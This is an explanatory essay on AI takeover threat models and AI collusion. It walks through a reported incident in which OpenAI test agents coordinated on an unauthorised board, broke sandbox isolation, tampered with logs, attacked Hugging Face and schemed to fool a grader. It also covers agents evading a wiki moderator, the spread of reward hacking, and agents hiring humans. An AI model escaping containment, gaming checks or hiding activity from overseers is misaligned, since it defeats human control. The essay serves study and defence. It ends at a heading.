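# Could AI Systems Organise, Gain Powerful Technology with Human Help, and Take Control?

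## What the question asks

In an AI takeover, AI systems suddenly or gradually gain control over humanity's future, irreversibly and against the will of most people. In one widely discussed scenario, capable AI systems already at work inside companies and governments begin to coordinate towards aims that nobody meant them to have. Some people help them, a few knowingly and many without realising it. With that help, the systems gain powerful technology, such as new weapons or command of existing ones, and use it to take control and keep it.

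This section defines several terms that writers on the subject use loosely. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and thousands of instances of the same model can run at once. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages. A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its developers or users intended. Human-level AI can do most intellectual work roughly as well as a skilled human professional. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks.

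### Ability and motive

Whether AI systems would want control is a separate question from whether they could get it. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, discusses the reasons for thinking that AI might seek power separately from the reasons for thinking that it might obtain it. The philosopher Leonard Dung builds the same distinction into a formal argument. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he reasons that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, then it will succeed. "Capable" here has to mean capable despite everything people might do to resist.

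Researchers can study ability alone by assuming the motive. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does this in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then works out what would happen. He thinks the answer matters even before anyone has settled the question of motive, because very few things could end human civilisation if they tried, and anyone proposing to build another ought to explain why it would be safe. The two questions also call for different evidence. To learn about motive, researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour. Ability depends at least as much on computer security, factories, armies and the conduct of the people who help or resist.

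The separation is not perfectly clean, because a system's chance of winning affects whether it would try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works through this in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024). He assumes an AI that chooses rationally and judges its own prospects fairly well. A simplified version of his reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success, *S* the value it places on a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one, and *B* the value of the best outcome it can get without trying. Then an attempt makes sense, by the AI's own lights, only if

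*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*, or equivalently *p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*), as long as it prefers success to failure.

Suppose an AI values a failed takeover at 0, a successful one at 100, and peaceful cooperation at 60. It would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 60%. If it were almost certain to succeed, it would cooperate only if it valued cooperation nearly as much as ruling the world.

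Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments depend heavily on that near-certainty. One of them concerns an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The story works only if the AI gives up or risks almost nothing by attempting takeover. With worse odds, or fewer routes to power, the AI's aversion to failure starts to matter, as do any inhibitions it has about lying or harming people along the way. Obstacles to takeover may therefore protect people both by defeating some attempts and by deterring others, though they won't deter an AI that overrates its chances.

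### What counts as a takeover

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment, and asks what has to be true for seizing power to have that result. An AI system that runs a power grid, for example, has a good deal of power, but people have lost little if the grid's operators can still replace it tomorrow, and disempowerment begins when the operators can no longer do so.

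Karnofsky uses a stricter term, "defeat", by which he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. A takeover in the broader sense need not involve violence. One reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay imagined AI systems that obey the law, outcompete people and end up owning almost everything, and thought this much better than a violent seizure of power. Under the definition above, it would be a takeover only if most people objected and could no longer undo it. That boundary is blurry, since people may not notice when they cross it.

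Three neighbouring dangers are easy to confuse with takeover: accidents, misuse, and coups by people who use AI.

In an accident, a system fails to do what its makers wanted. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone that fires at innocent civilians. Better judgement by the machine would have prevented both, so engineers can reasonably expect greater capability to prevent such accidents. In a takeover, the system succeeds at something its makers did not want, and greater capability makes it more dangerous. Bostrom argues that making a system smarter improves safety while the system is still dumb, but increases the danger once it is smart.

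In misuse, a person has the harmful aim and the AI is a tool for carrying it out. The boundary is less clear when someone deliberately gives an AI hostile aims and releases it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect at least some people to attempt this, and note that the makers of a program called ChaosGPT did so shortly after OpenAI launched its GPT-4 model. If such a system gained and kept control, that would be a takeover, regardless of who started it.

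A coup is closer still, because the same robot armies and hacked weapons might bring it about, but it differs from an AI takeover in who holds control at the end. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, deals with small groups of people who use AI to seize a state and then stay in charge. It allows that a coup's leaders might unknowingly rely on misaligned systems that later push them aside.

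### The argument in five premises

The case that AI systems could take control, if they tried, comes down to five claims.

1. Enough AI systems can act together.
2. They can obtain the human help they need.
3. They can develop or acquire decisive technology.
4. They can turn that technology into control that people cannot reverse.
5. The capability gap is large enough for all of this to succeed against resistance.

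Acting together here means collusion, or cooperation among AI systems against the wishes of the people responsible for them. This requires more than similar aims, because the systems would have to find one another, agree on a plan and keep to it while people were watching them.

The people in the second premise are human collaborators, meaning anyone whose work helps AI systems gain control, knowingly or not. They include a technician who installs servers for what looks like an ordinary company, and a turncoat adviser, who knowingly gives AI systems advice, access or expertise against other people's interests.

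Technology then has to become hard power, the ability to compel others by physical force or a credible threat of it. For an invention on a computer to provide that power, people or AI systems must build it, deploy it and hold what they gain against opponents who will adapt.

The capability gap in the fifth premise is how far one party exceeds another in quality of thought, speed, numbers or technology. At the extreme, the gap gives the stronger party a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all others combined.

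The argument needs all five claims, so doubt about any of them lowers the chance that the whole argument holds. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) relies on this kind of reasoning. Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company equipped with attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones, concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he thinks the worst cases are improbable because so many unlikely events would have to happen together.

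That is a serious consideration, though the arithmetic can mislead. Most of the premises could be met in several ways. By Steckler's own account, AI systems could seize existing weapons, build new ones, or get armies to stand down, any of which might be enough. The premises also tend to be true or false together. A system able to design a new weapon would probably be good at finding people to build it, and a large enough capability gap would make every other step easier. A single system with an enormous lead might hardly need allies of either kind. The fifth premise is therefore better understood as a measure of how hard the first four are than as a final step.

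The people resisting a takeover would have AI systems too. If many companies and governments each held capable AI, the resulting balance of power might prevent any one of them from overwhelming the rest. Karnofsky accepts this as an answer to many horror stories about new weapons, but argues that it would not help if the AI systems had more in common with each other than with their owners, because the systems people counted on for defence would then be on the other side. His argument fails if AI systems cannot or will not collude on a large scale, since the balance of power would still hold.

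### From one mind to a population

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the scenario its best-known form in *Superintelligence*. It has a single AI at its centre. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to a system trying to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
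- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and again for escape
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for a takeover

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system would not have to start with all six superpowers, because it could use some skills to gain others. An AI that was very good at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills.

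The takeover has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. In the second, the AI does most of the work of improving itself, which causes a rapid rise in its capability called an intelligence explosion. It also gains any superpowers it still lacks. In the third phase, covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control. In the fourth, overt implementation, the AI acts openly, perhaps beginning by killing the people who could oppose it.

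Bostrom calls the move from hiding to striking the treacherous turn. A weak AI behaves well because good behaviour keeps it running and earns it trust, and it stops once it is strong enough not to need either. A friendly system and a patient hostile one would therefore produce the same results in safety tests. Bostrom adds that the AI need not be deceitful from the beginning. An AI with the goal of pleasing its sponsor might serve that person well for years, until it became intelligent enough to see that it could please them more by implanting electrodes in their brain.

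*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, defends a position close to Bostrom's. MIRI sees no reason for progress to pause at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to being able to beat any human player. This shows how short the human-level stage can be. It is weaker evidence about gaining power in the world, because an AI can't practise conquering a country the way it can practise Go, by playing itself millions of times under fixed rules.

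The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, attacked a more basic assumption, that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that the small increase in brain size and complexity separating humans from other apes was followed by an enormous gain in power. Davis answered that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had brought no such gain. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

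Members of the reading group also argued that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people now, yet had no cities, engines or bombs. Those came after large numbers of people had shared knowledge and added to it. Another member replied that even Stone Age humans had spread across the planet while chimpanzees had not, so individual intelligence must matter too. Both points seem right. But if much of human power comes from numbers and shared knowledge, a takeover might not require a genius.

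Karnofsky argues that AI systems could take control without being superintelligent. He grants that superintelligence would be dangerous, but he assumes systems only about as able as skilled people, which one company could soon run in the hundreds of millions. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation with only an internet connection, and few people would feel safe just because that population was far away.

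In Karnofsky's story, businesses would create most of the AI population themselves because it was profitable, and would bring it into company decisions, vehicles and perhaps military equipment, so his story also doesn't depend on a sudden escape from a laboratory. The systems would mostly behave until they saw a chance to rise together, much as a discontented population avoids hopeless attacks on its government. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, since people in civil wars and revolutions often go from peace to fighting very quickly.

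Bostrom's version requires a single system so capable that it can outmanoeuvre everyone else combined. Karnofsky's doesn't require any AI system to be individually more capable than humans, but the systems must rival humanity in numbers and resources and stay allied with each other.

Recent descriptions of advanced AI tend to combine the two. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, each able to work alone or with the others. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but adds that slow responses from the physical world or other software might limit it. Steckler quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how such a population might gain control. In her account,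 people hand more and more work to AI agents until a "rogue swarm" runs the AI company and the development of its successors. By then, governments and armies may also depend on those systems.

### The starting point in late 2026

AI systems have improved quickly at intellectual work. On a demanding set of science questions, the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing. Two years later, MacAskill and Moorhouse report, the best models outscored experts with doctoral training. In January 2026 Amodei thought that powerful AI, as he defines it, might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer. By the end of October, according to Steckler, AI agents had escaped from sandboxes (environments meant to be closed off from outside systems), hacked companies and probed government websites. One of these incidents, which Cotra investigated, involved OpenAI and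 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. AI systems can do much less in the physical world. The "AI-enabled" drones that armed forces now use still mostly have human pilots, and their software is built for particular tasks, with no general-purpose model on board. People also have to switch the drones on by hand or load them onto a catapult before they can fly.

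## Whether many AI systems could act together

The first premise has more direct evidence than the other four, because AI agents already work in groups, and in 2026 some organised without permission. How far that evidence applies to a takeover depends on what acting together requires. People often conflate four conditions, any of which can hold without the others: the systems have the same goal, are copies of one model, can communicate, and can keep agreements.

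### Goals, copies, channels and promises

Two AI systems can have identically worded goals and still be rivals. For example, if each wants its own work to win the only prize, at most one can succeed. A shared goal leads to cooperation when the systems want the same outcome, whoever brings it about. Systems with different final goals can also cooperate if they need the same thing along the way, such as money, computing power or a way past the same guard.

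Copies of one model share their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a given input, but they can be given opposing tasks. A company could tell one copy to break into a network and another to defend it, just as a chess program can play both sides of a game and try to win with each. If the copies have no aims beyond these tasks, they are opponents. If training has given both of them a further aim and their owners stand in its way, they might cooperate to pursue it.

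*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a mild version of this case, in which agents served different users who competed for something scarce. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, it compared a single agent serving everyone with a team with one agent per user. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, the team achieved 30%, and a team whose members could not exchange messages achieved 7%. In the larger teams, many agents never did anything. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on the Chinese model Qwen cancelled or shrank their peers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

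So copies of a model don't automatically work well as a team. But much of the loss seems to have come from nobody setting priorities, which was fairly easy to fix. When the researchers added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, the Claude teams outperformed the single agent in groups of four and eight users. These agents also had no common interest against their users, so the experiment doesn't show whether copies would abandon competing tasks to pursue such an interest.

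Being identical can make it harder for AI systems to work together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. A good division finishes eight jobs, but if all nine agents choose the same service, they finish six at most. With two of the models, groups did markedly better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. Thinking alike helps when every copy should do the same thing, such as wait for a signal, but copies that need to take different roles must have something that distinguishes them.

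Communication can do that, though it doesn't always help. Another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find places for urgent patients. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and in about 70% with them. (The silent teams could still read shared patient notes.)

Agreements are hardest to keep when one party has already received its benefit and the other can't punish it for backing out. People rely on courts, contracts and reputations to enforce agreements. AI systems plotting against their owners would have no courts, yet they might have to keep promises to stay hidden for months, turn down good offers from people, and afterwards share control with partners they no longer needed.

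### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Along the way, agents broke through the isolation OpenAI had set up and tampered with some records of their own actions.

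Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They traced the main board to one agent with an impossible task. Such tasks were common. The test's developers estimate that the specified flaw is no use in 30 to 40% of the programs. Late on July 8, this agent posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages.

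Within hours, the agents could work out any flag without breaking in. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

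The agents' work was recognisably organised. About ten hours after the first post, the founding agent handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents specialised in "lanes" and developed rules for shared equipment. Each piece of equipment had an owner, and other agents could call for a hold or veto a risky plan. In one team, an owner stopped responding and a file in its care disappeared. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, heard no veto and replaced the file. The owner thanked the teammate when it came back.

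Other arrangements worked less well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a high-stakes plan and then went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes one agent's complaint that others were blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. OpenAI also describes an agent that stopped because it doubted that the attack was allowed, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A group that accepts orders so readily can grow quickly, but it should also be easy to infiltrate.

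Some agents gave up their own tasks for the group. An agent that experimented on the grader could ruin its own run, and in some cases the others would get the result only after it had shut down. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent agreed and then tried to delay for two hours. Another urged it to honour its commitment because the result would save hundreds, and it reasoned that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead.

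These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers had already seen their flag by illegitimate means and thought the grader would fail them whatever they did. The agent that invented one kind of experiment backed out when its turn came, because it judged the risk to its run too high for such a small benefit. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra says that agents would generally accept a loss for a large benefit to the rest, but not for a small one. The investigators did not notice any agents free riding on the others' work.

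The agents organised deliberately, though for an odd purpose. Cotra says the investigators couldn't at first rule out that the holds and vetoes were play-acting, since models learn from a great deal of human writing about teams and plots. On their third visit to OpenAI, a fuller set of transcripts let them follow projects from one agent to the next, and they saw that the agents were building on each other's results and achieving things none could have achieved alone.

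### A conspiracy to pass a test

The agents attacked to get a passing mark. The investigators had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined the attack at its busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 wanted to help their peers. It did not list power over people as a reason.

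The modest aim also made cooperation easy. One agent's passing did not stop another from passing, so agents lost little by sharing what they learned. Partners who took control of the world would have to divide that control. The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies can organise around a common obstacle, but much weaker evidence that they would keep their promises to each other once their interests conflicted.

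Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but this seldom stopped them. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that proposed the email obeyed. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had nobody to tell.

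The agents and their setting were also unusual. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to its products. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their agreement with the company limited them to seven questions about a period of less than three weeks. They could not run the main model. They could read only a small fraction of the transcripts themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that Sol was covering for the other agents, but they admit they could have missed it.

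Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. This describes the incident's severity and doesn't mean that a takeover has a 50% chance of happening or that the second half would be as easy as the first. The agents she studied could not launch more agents and depended on runs that OpenAI had started. Their activity dropped sharply on July 12 after many of those runs ended at once, including those of all the attack's main coordinators. The investigators never learned why the runs ended.

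Cotra worries that some of the missing pieces might be easy to add. The agents barely thought about people, but she suspects that if the paper they read had described human reviewers, they would have planned around the reviewers as energetically as they planned around the grader.

Others consider the incident less significant. Recorded Future, a security company, published *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* in its series on hype about AI. A commenter on a copy of Cotra's post from her blog, Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful for doing so. This may well be right about the motive, but agents that can organise themselves to pass a test have many of the skills they would need to organise for something else.

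Some weeks earlier, agents had turned DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers, into another message board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks, under 3,700 names they chose themselves. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents started posting on May 24, and a moderator noticed and cleaned up on June 2. In the middle of June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ.

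The researchers who found the wiki concluded that the agents used it mainly to help each other succeed at their task (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. If so, it would be a second case of agents finding a communication channel and pooling their work, this time while adapting to a person who was obstructing them.

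There may be more such cases than the public knows about. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reported that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though most of the finds are small and many lack independent confirmation.

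### Imitation and carelessness

Groups of agents can also misbehave without organising. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code to trick it, although their instructions forbade this. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

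Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This looks like imitation. The agents made no plans and assigned no roles. A conspiracy would also need persuasion and persistence. A message endorsing the cheat didn't increase copying. When the cheating agent posted one, 53 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again within the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

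Honest agents also had some influence. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two, although a warning helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A mixed group of models might contain some that refuse to cheat. Relying on any one developer's models for this would be unwise. In another study, cited by Vaid, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

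Carelessness is a different problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

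The teams tended to miss more sepsis cases than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the difference was about 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

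The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it would harm patients, or fix it once they knew. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down what safety required worked best.

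None of the agents in these teams was colluding. But diffusion of responsibility could help agents that were, because they wouldn't have to recruit every other agent. A core of organisers could be enough if a larger number of agents left misconduct for somebody else to deal with.

### Whether one of them would inform

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, used to think that a conspiracy of AI systems would collapse as soon as one of them told a human. Simple arithmetic seems to support that view. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a human, the probability that all would stay silent would be 0.999 to the power of 1,200, or about 30%. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be less than one in 100,000.

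Patel dropped the objection after the incident because it assumed that the systems would decide independently. Unlike people, who grow up separately and turn out differently, copies of one model tend to reach the same conclusions when they face similar tasks with similar instructions. If one of them keeps quiet, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, they all decide alike, and the chance that they all keep quiet is 99.9% however many there are.

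Shared training makes collusion easier in other ways. The agents in July often understood each other's messages at once, even when the messages seemed to investigators to lack the context needed to understand them. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messaging began as a side effect of training agents to work together on authorised tasks. Patel adds that developers may start training groups of agents for the group's success, which could make them more cooperative than people are. Even misaligned systems with quite different aims might all want to stop people from correcting them.

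That last interest gives them a reason to remove human control but doesn't settle what should replace it. Two systems could agree on nearly every practical question and still have incompatible goals for the same land, energy and computers. Small differences in goals therefore matter more as the systems get closer to taking control, and a system that expects to lose a later dispute over what replaces human control has less reason to help remove it.

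Similarity can also work in people's favour. If developers trained a model to report misconduct reliably, nearly every copy would do it, and the copies could hardly begin a plot. People could also reward AIs that report, for example with computing time or a promise to pursue some of the AIs' aims. In Carlsmith's inequality, this raises *B*, the best outcome an AI can get without attempting a takeover. This works only if the AI wants something that people can provide and trusts them to provide it. The AI also has to know where to report, and some agents in July thought they didn't.

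People may be able to detect a plot without an informer by reading the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring this reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This protection depends on the monitor, which is usually an AI model too, not joining the plot.

### Bargains between rival systems

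Every agent that the investigators identified in the July attack ran on an OpenAI model. Systems from rival developers would find it harder to act together, because they would have different training, perhaps different goals, and owners who want them to compete. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes such systems colluding. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese systems are misaligned in different ways, and their governments rely on them to negotiate an end to the arms race. The two systems agree to design a common successor. Officials believe it will enforce a peace treaty, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two systems' goals, and humanity loses control to it.

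Both systems might prefer building a successor with agreed goals to fighting each other. If each has an even chance of winning a conflict that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, fighting would give each an average of 40% of the total, while an equal split would give each 50%. The successor would also address the problem of broken promises, because neither system would have to trust the other once the successor held power. But they would have to be able to give it exactly the goals they had agreed on, and each would have to check that the other had not secretly added something else. Human developers can't yet do this reliably, which is why misaligned systems exist, and the early ones might be no better at it.

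People could also try to turn the systems against each other by offering one of them a better deal. Suppose a system thinks a joint takeover has a 70% chance of success, and that its partner would then be 60% likely to honour an equal split. If it counts every other result as worthless, the bargain is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 50%, or 21% of the total. A smaller share guaranteed by people might be more attractive, especially to a system that dislikes risk. Something like this happens in the other ending of *AI 2027*, where the American system stays loyal to its owners and the misaligned Chinese one betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in space.

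The strategy would work best early, while people can still follow what the systems tell each other and no developer is so far ahead that its system needs no partner. It becomes much harder once governments have let the systems take over the negotiations, because the people who would have to make the better offer may not know that the systems are discussing a bargain.

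## Why AI systems would need human helpers, and who might help

AI systems that could act together would still lack some of the abilities and knowledge that people have. A person can carry equipment into a building, sign a contract, give an order that others will follow, or know which official procedures everyone in an office ignores. The second premise of the takeover argument is that AI systems could get people to provide this kind of help.

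### What people have that software lacks

Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, has encountered all four needs on a small scale. In San Francisco, it gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and a shop, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock and set the prices. It needed people to staff the shop, so it advertised, held interviews with its camera off and hired two people. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent running an Andon café posted a job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, all without human involvement.

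Legal standing was harder to get. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, and Moneywise quotes one of its founders explaining that they had to sign the shop's lease themselves. The law does not treat AI systems as people, so they can't own buildings or sue suppliers. To get servers that nobody else could switch off, an AI would need a person or a company to hold them. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent the property and the machines, and the authorities struggle to spot the danger because everything officially belongs to people.

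AI systems might also need human helpers who have authority, the power to give orders that others accept as legitimate. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna, the AI manager, spent months issuing warnings and arranging training for one employee, and recommended dismissal only after being reminded of its own rules. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The orders that matter in a takeover would be more like opening an armoury or telling the police to stay at home, and they work because many people believe that whoever gives them is entitled to. An AI might forge such an order, but the forgery can fail as soon as someone phones to check.

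People also know things that nobody has written down. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays a story about an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, the agent suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. In a weapons laboratory or a ministry, an outsider could read every manual and still not know which step usually goes wrong or whose approval is actually needed.

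### Which of these needs would shrink

Better robots would gradually reduce AI systems' need for people to do physical work. People build, install and repair robots, so for a while AI systems would still need technicians, though fewer of them than the ordinary workers the robots replaced. Online services have already removed some of the need for human help. An agent with a way to pay can rent computing power or order a machined part through a website without an accomplice at the supplier.

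AI systems may never need many people to help them gain legal standing. Legislators could let them own property, but a front company would work nearly as well, and one willing or careless director could serve thousands of AI agents.

AI systems' need for people with authority shrinks only as fast as institutions let the systems make decisions themselves. Andon Labs still approves Luna's larger purchases. If its staff stopped checking because Luna's choices had always turned out fine, Luna would gain authority without persuading anyone. Governments can slow this transfer of authority by requiring a person to confirm certain orders, provided that the person reviews each one before approving it.

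The need for people's unwritten knowledge is the hardest to predict. AI assistants that read an organisation's messages and sit in on its meetings will learn a lot about who really makes the decisions. They will learn less about how a machine sounds when it is working properly. AI systems doing research may also need human judgement for some time.

An attempt made soon would therefore need far more human help than one made after a decade of automation. This gives an AI a reason to wait, but waiting also gives people time to improve their defences and rival systems time to appear.

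### Seven kinds of collaborator

Human collaborators differ in what they know and why they help. The categories below overlap, and a person can move between them. For example, someone who starts by delivering parcels may come to suspect that something is wrong but carry on for the money.

| Collaborator | What they know | Why they help |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting worker | Nothing odd about the task | It is their job |
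| Paid worker who doesn't ask | That something may be wrong | Money |
| Deceived person | A false story about who they are dealing with | Trust in an invented person or firm |
| Attached user | That it is an AI, but perhaps not what it plans | Affection or loyalty |
| Threatened person | That refusing will cost them | Fear |
| Believer in succession | The aim, at least broadly | They think AI should succeed humanity |
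| Leader who feels in charge | That an AI is helping, but not what it is aiming at | Power, wealth or victory over rivals |

Some people, such as Luna's staff, already do ordinary work for AI employers. A marketplace called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for tasks in the physical world. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 of its early job posts. Of these, 99 came through channels built for software, but people can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI was the employer. The site's data labelled 300 of the 303 employers as human, including all 99, so applicants had no reliable way to tell whether they would be working for an AI.

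Some of the posts asked for help with fraud, such as opening accounts or standing in for somebody else. Half of all the posts paid $25 or less, yet they drew nearly 51,000 applications. Human employers were finding people to do such work without asking questions long before this. Earlier research cited by Mehta and Deshkumar found that about 30% of the jobs on another site, Freelancer.com, involved similar abuse.

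Only 37 of the 303 jobs showed as completed. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but Pérez Colomé (2026) calls the site's success "symbolic for now" in *Hire a human*. So plenty of people will apply to do a small, unexplained job for a stranger, but nobody has shown that they would do a long or dangerous one.

### The agent that invented people

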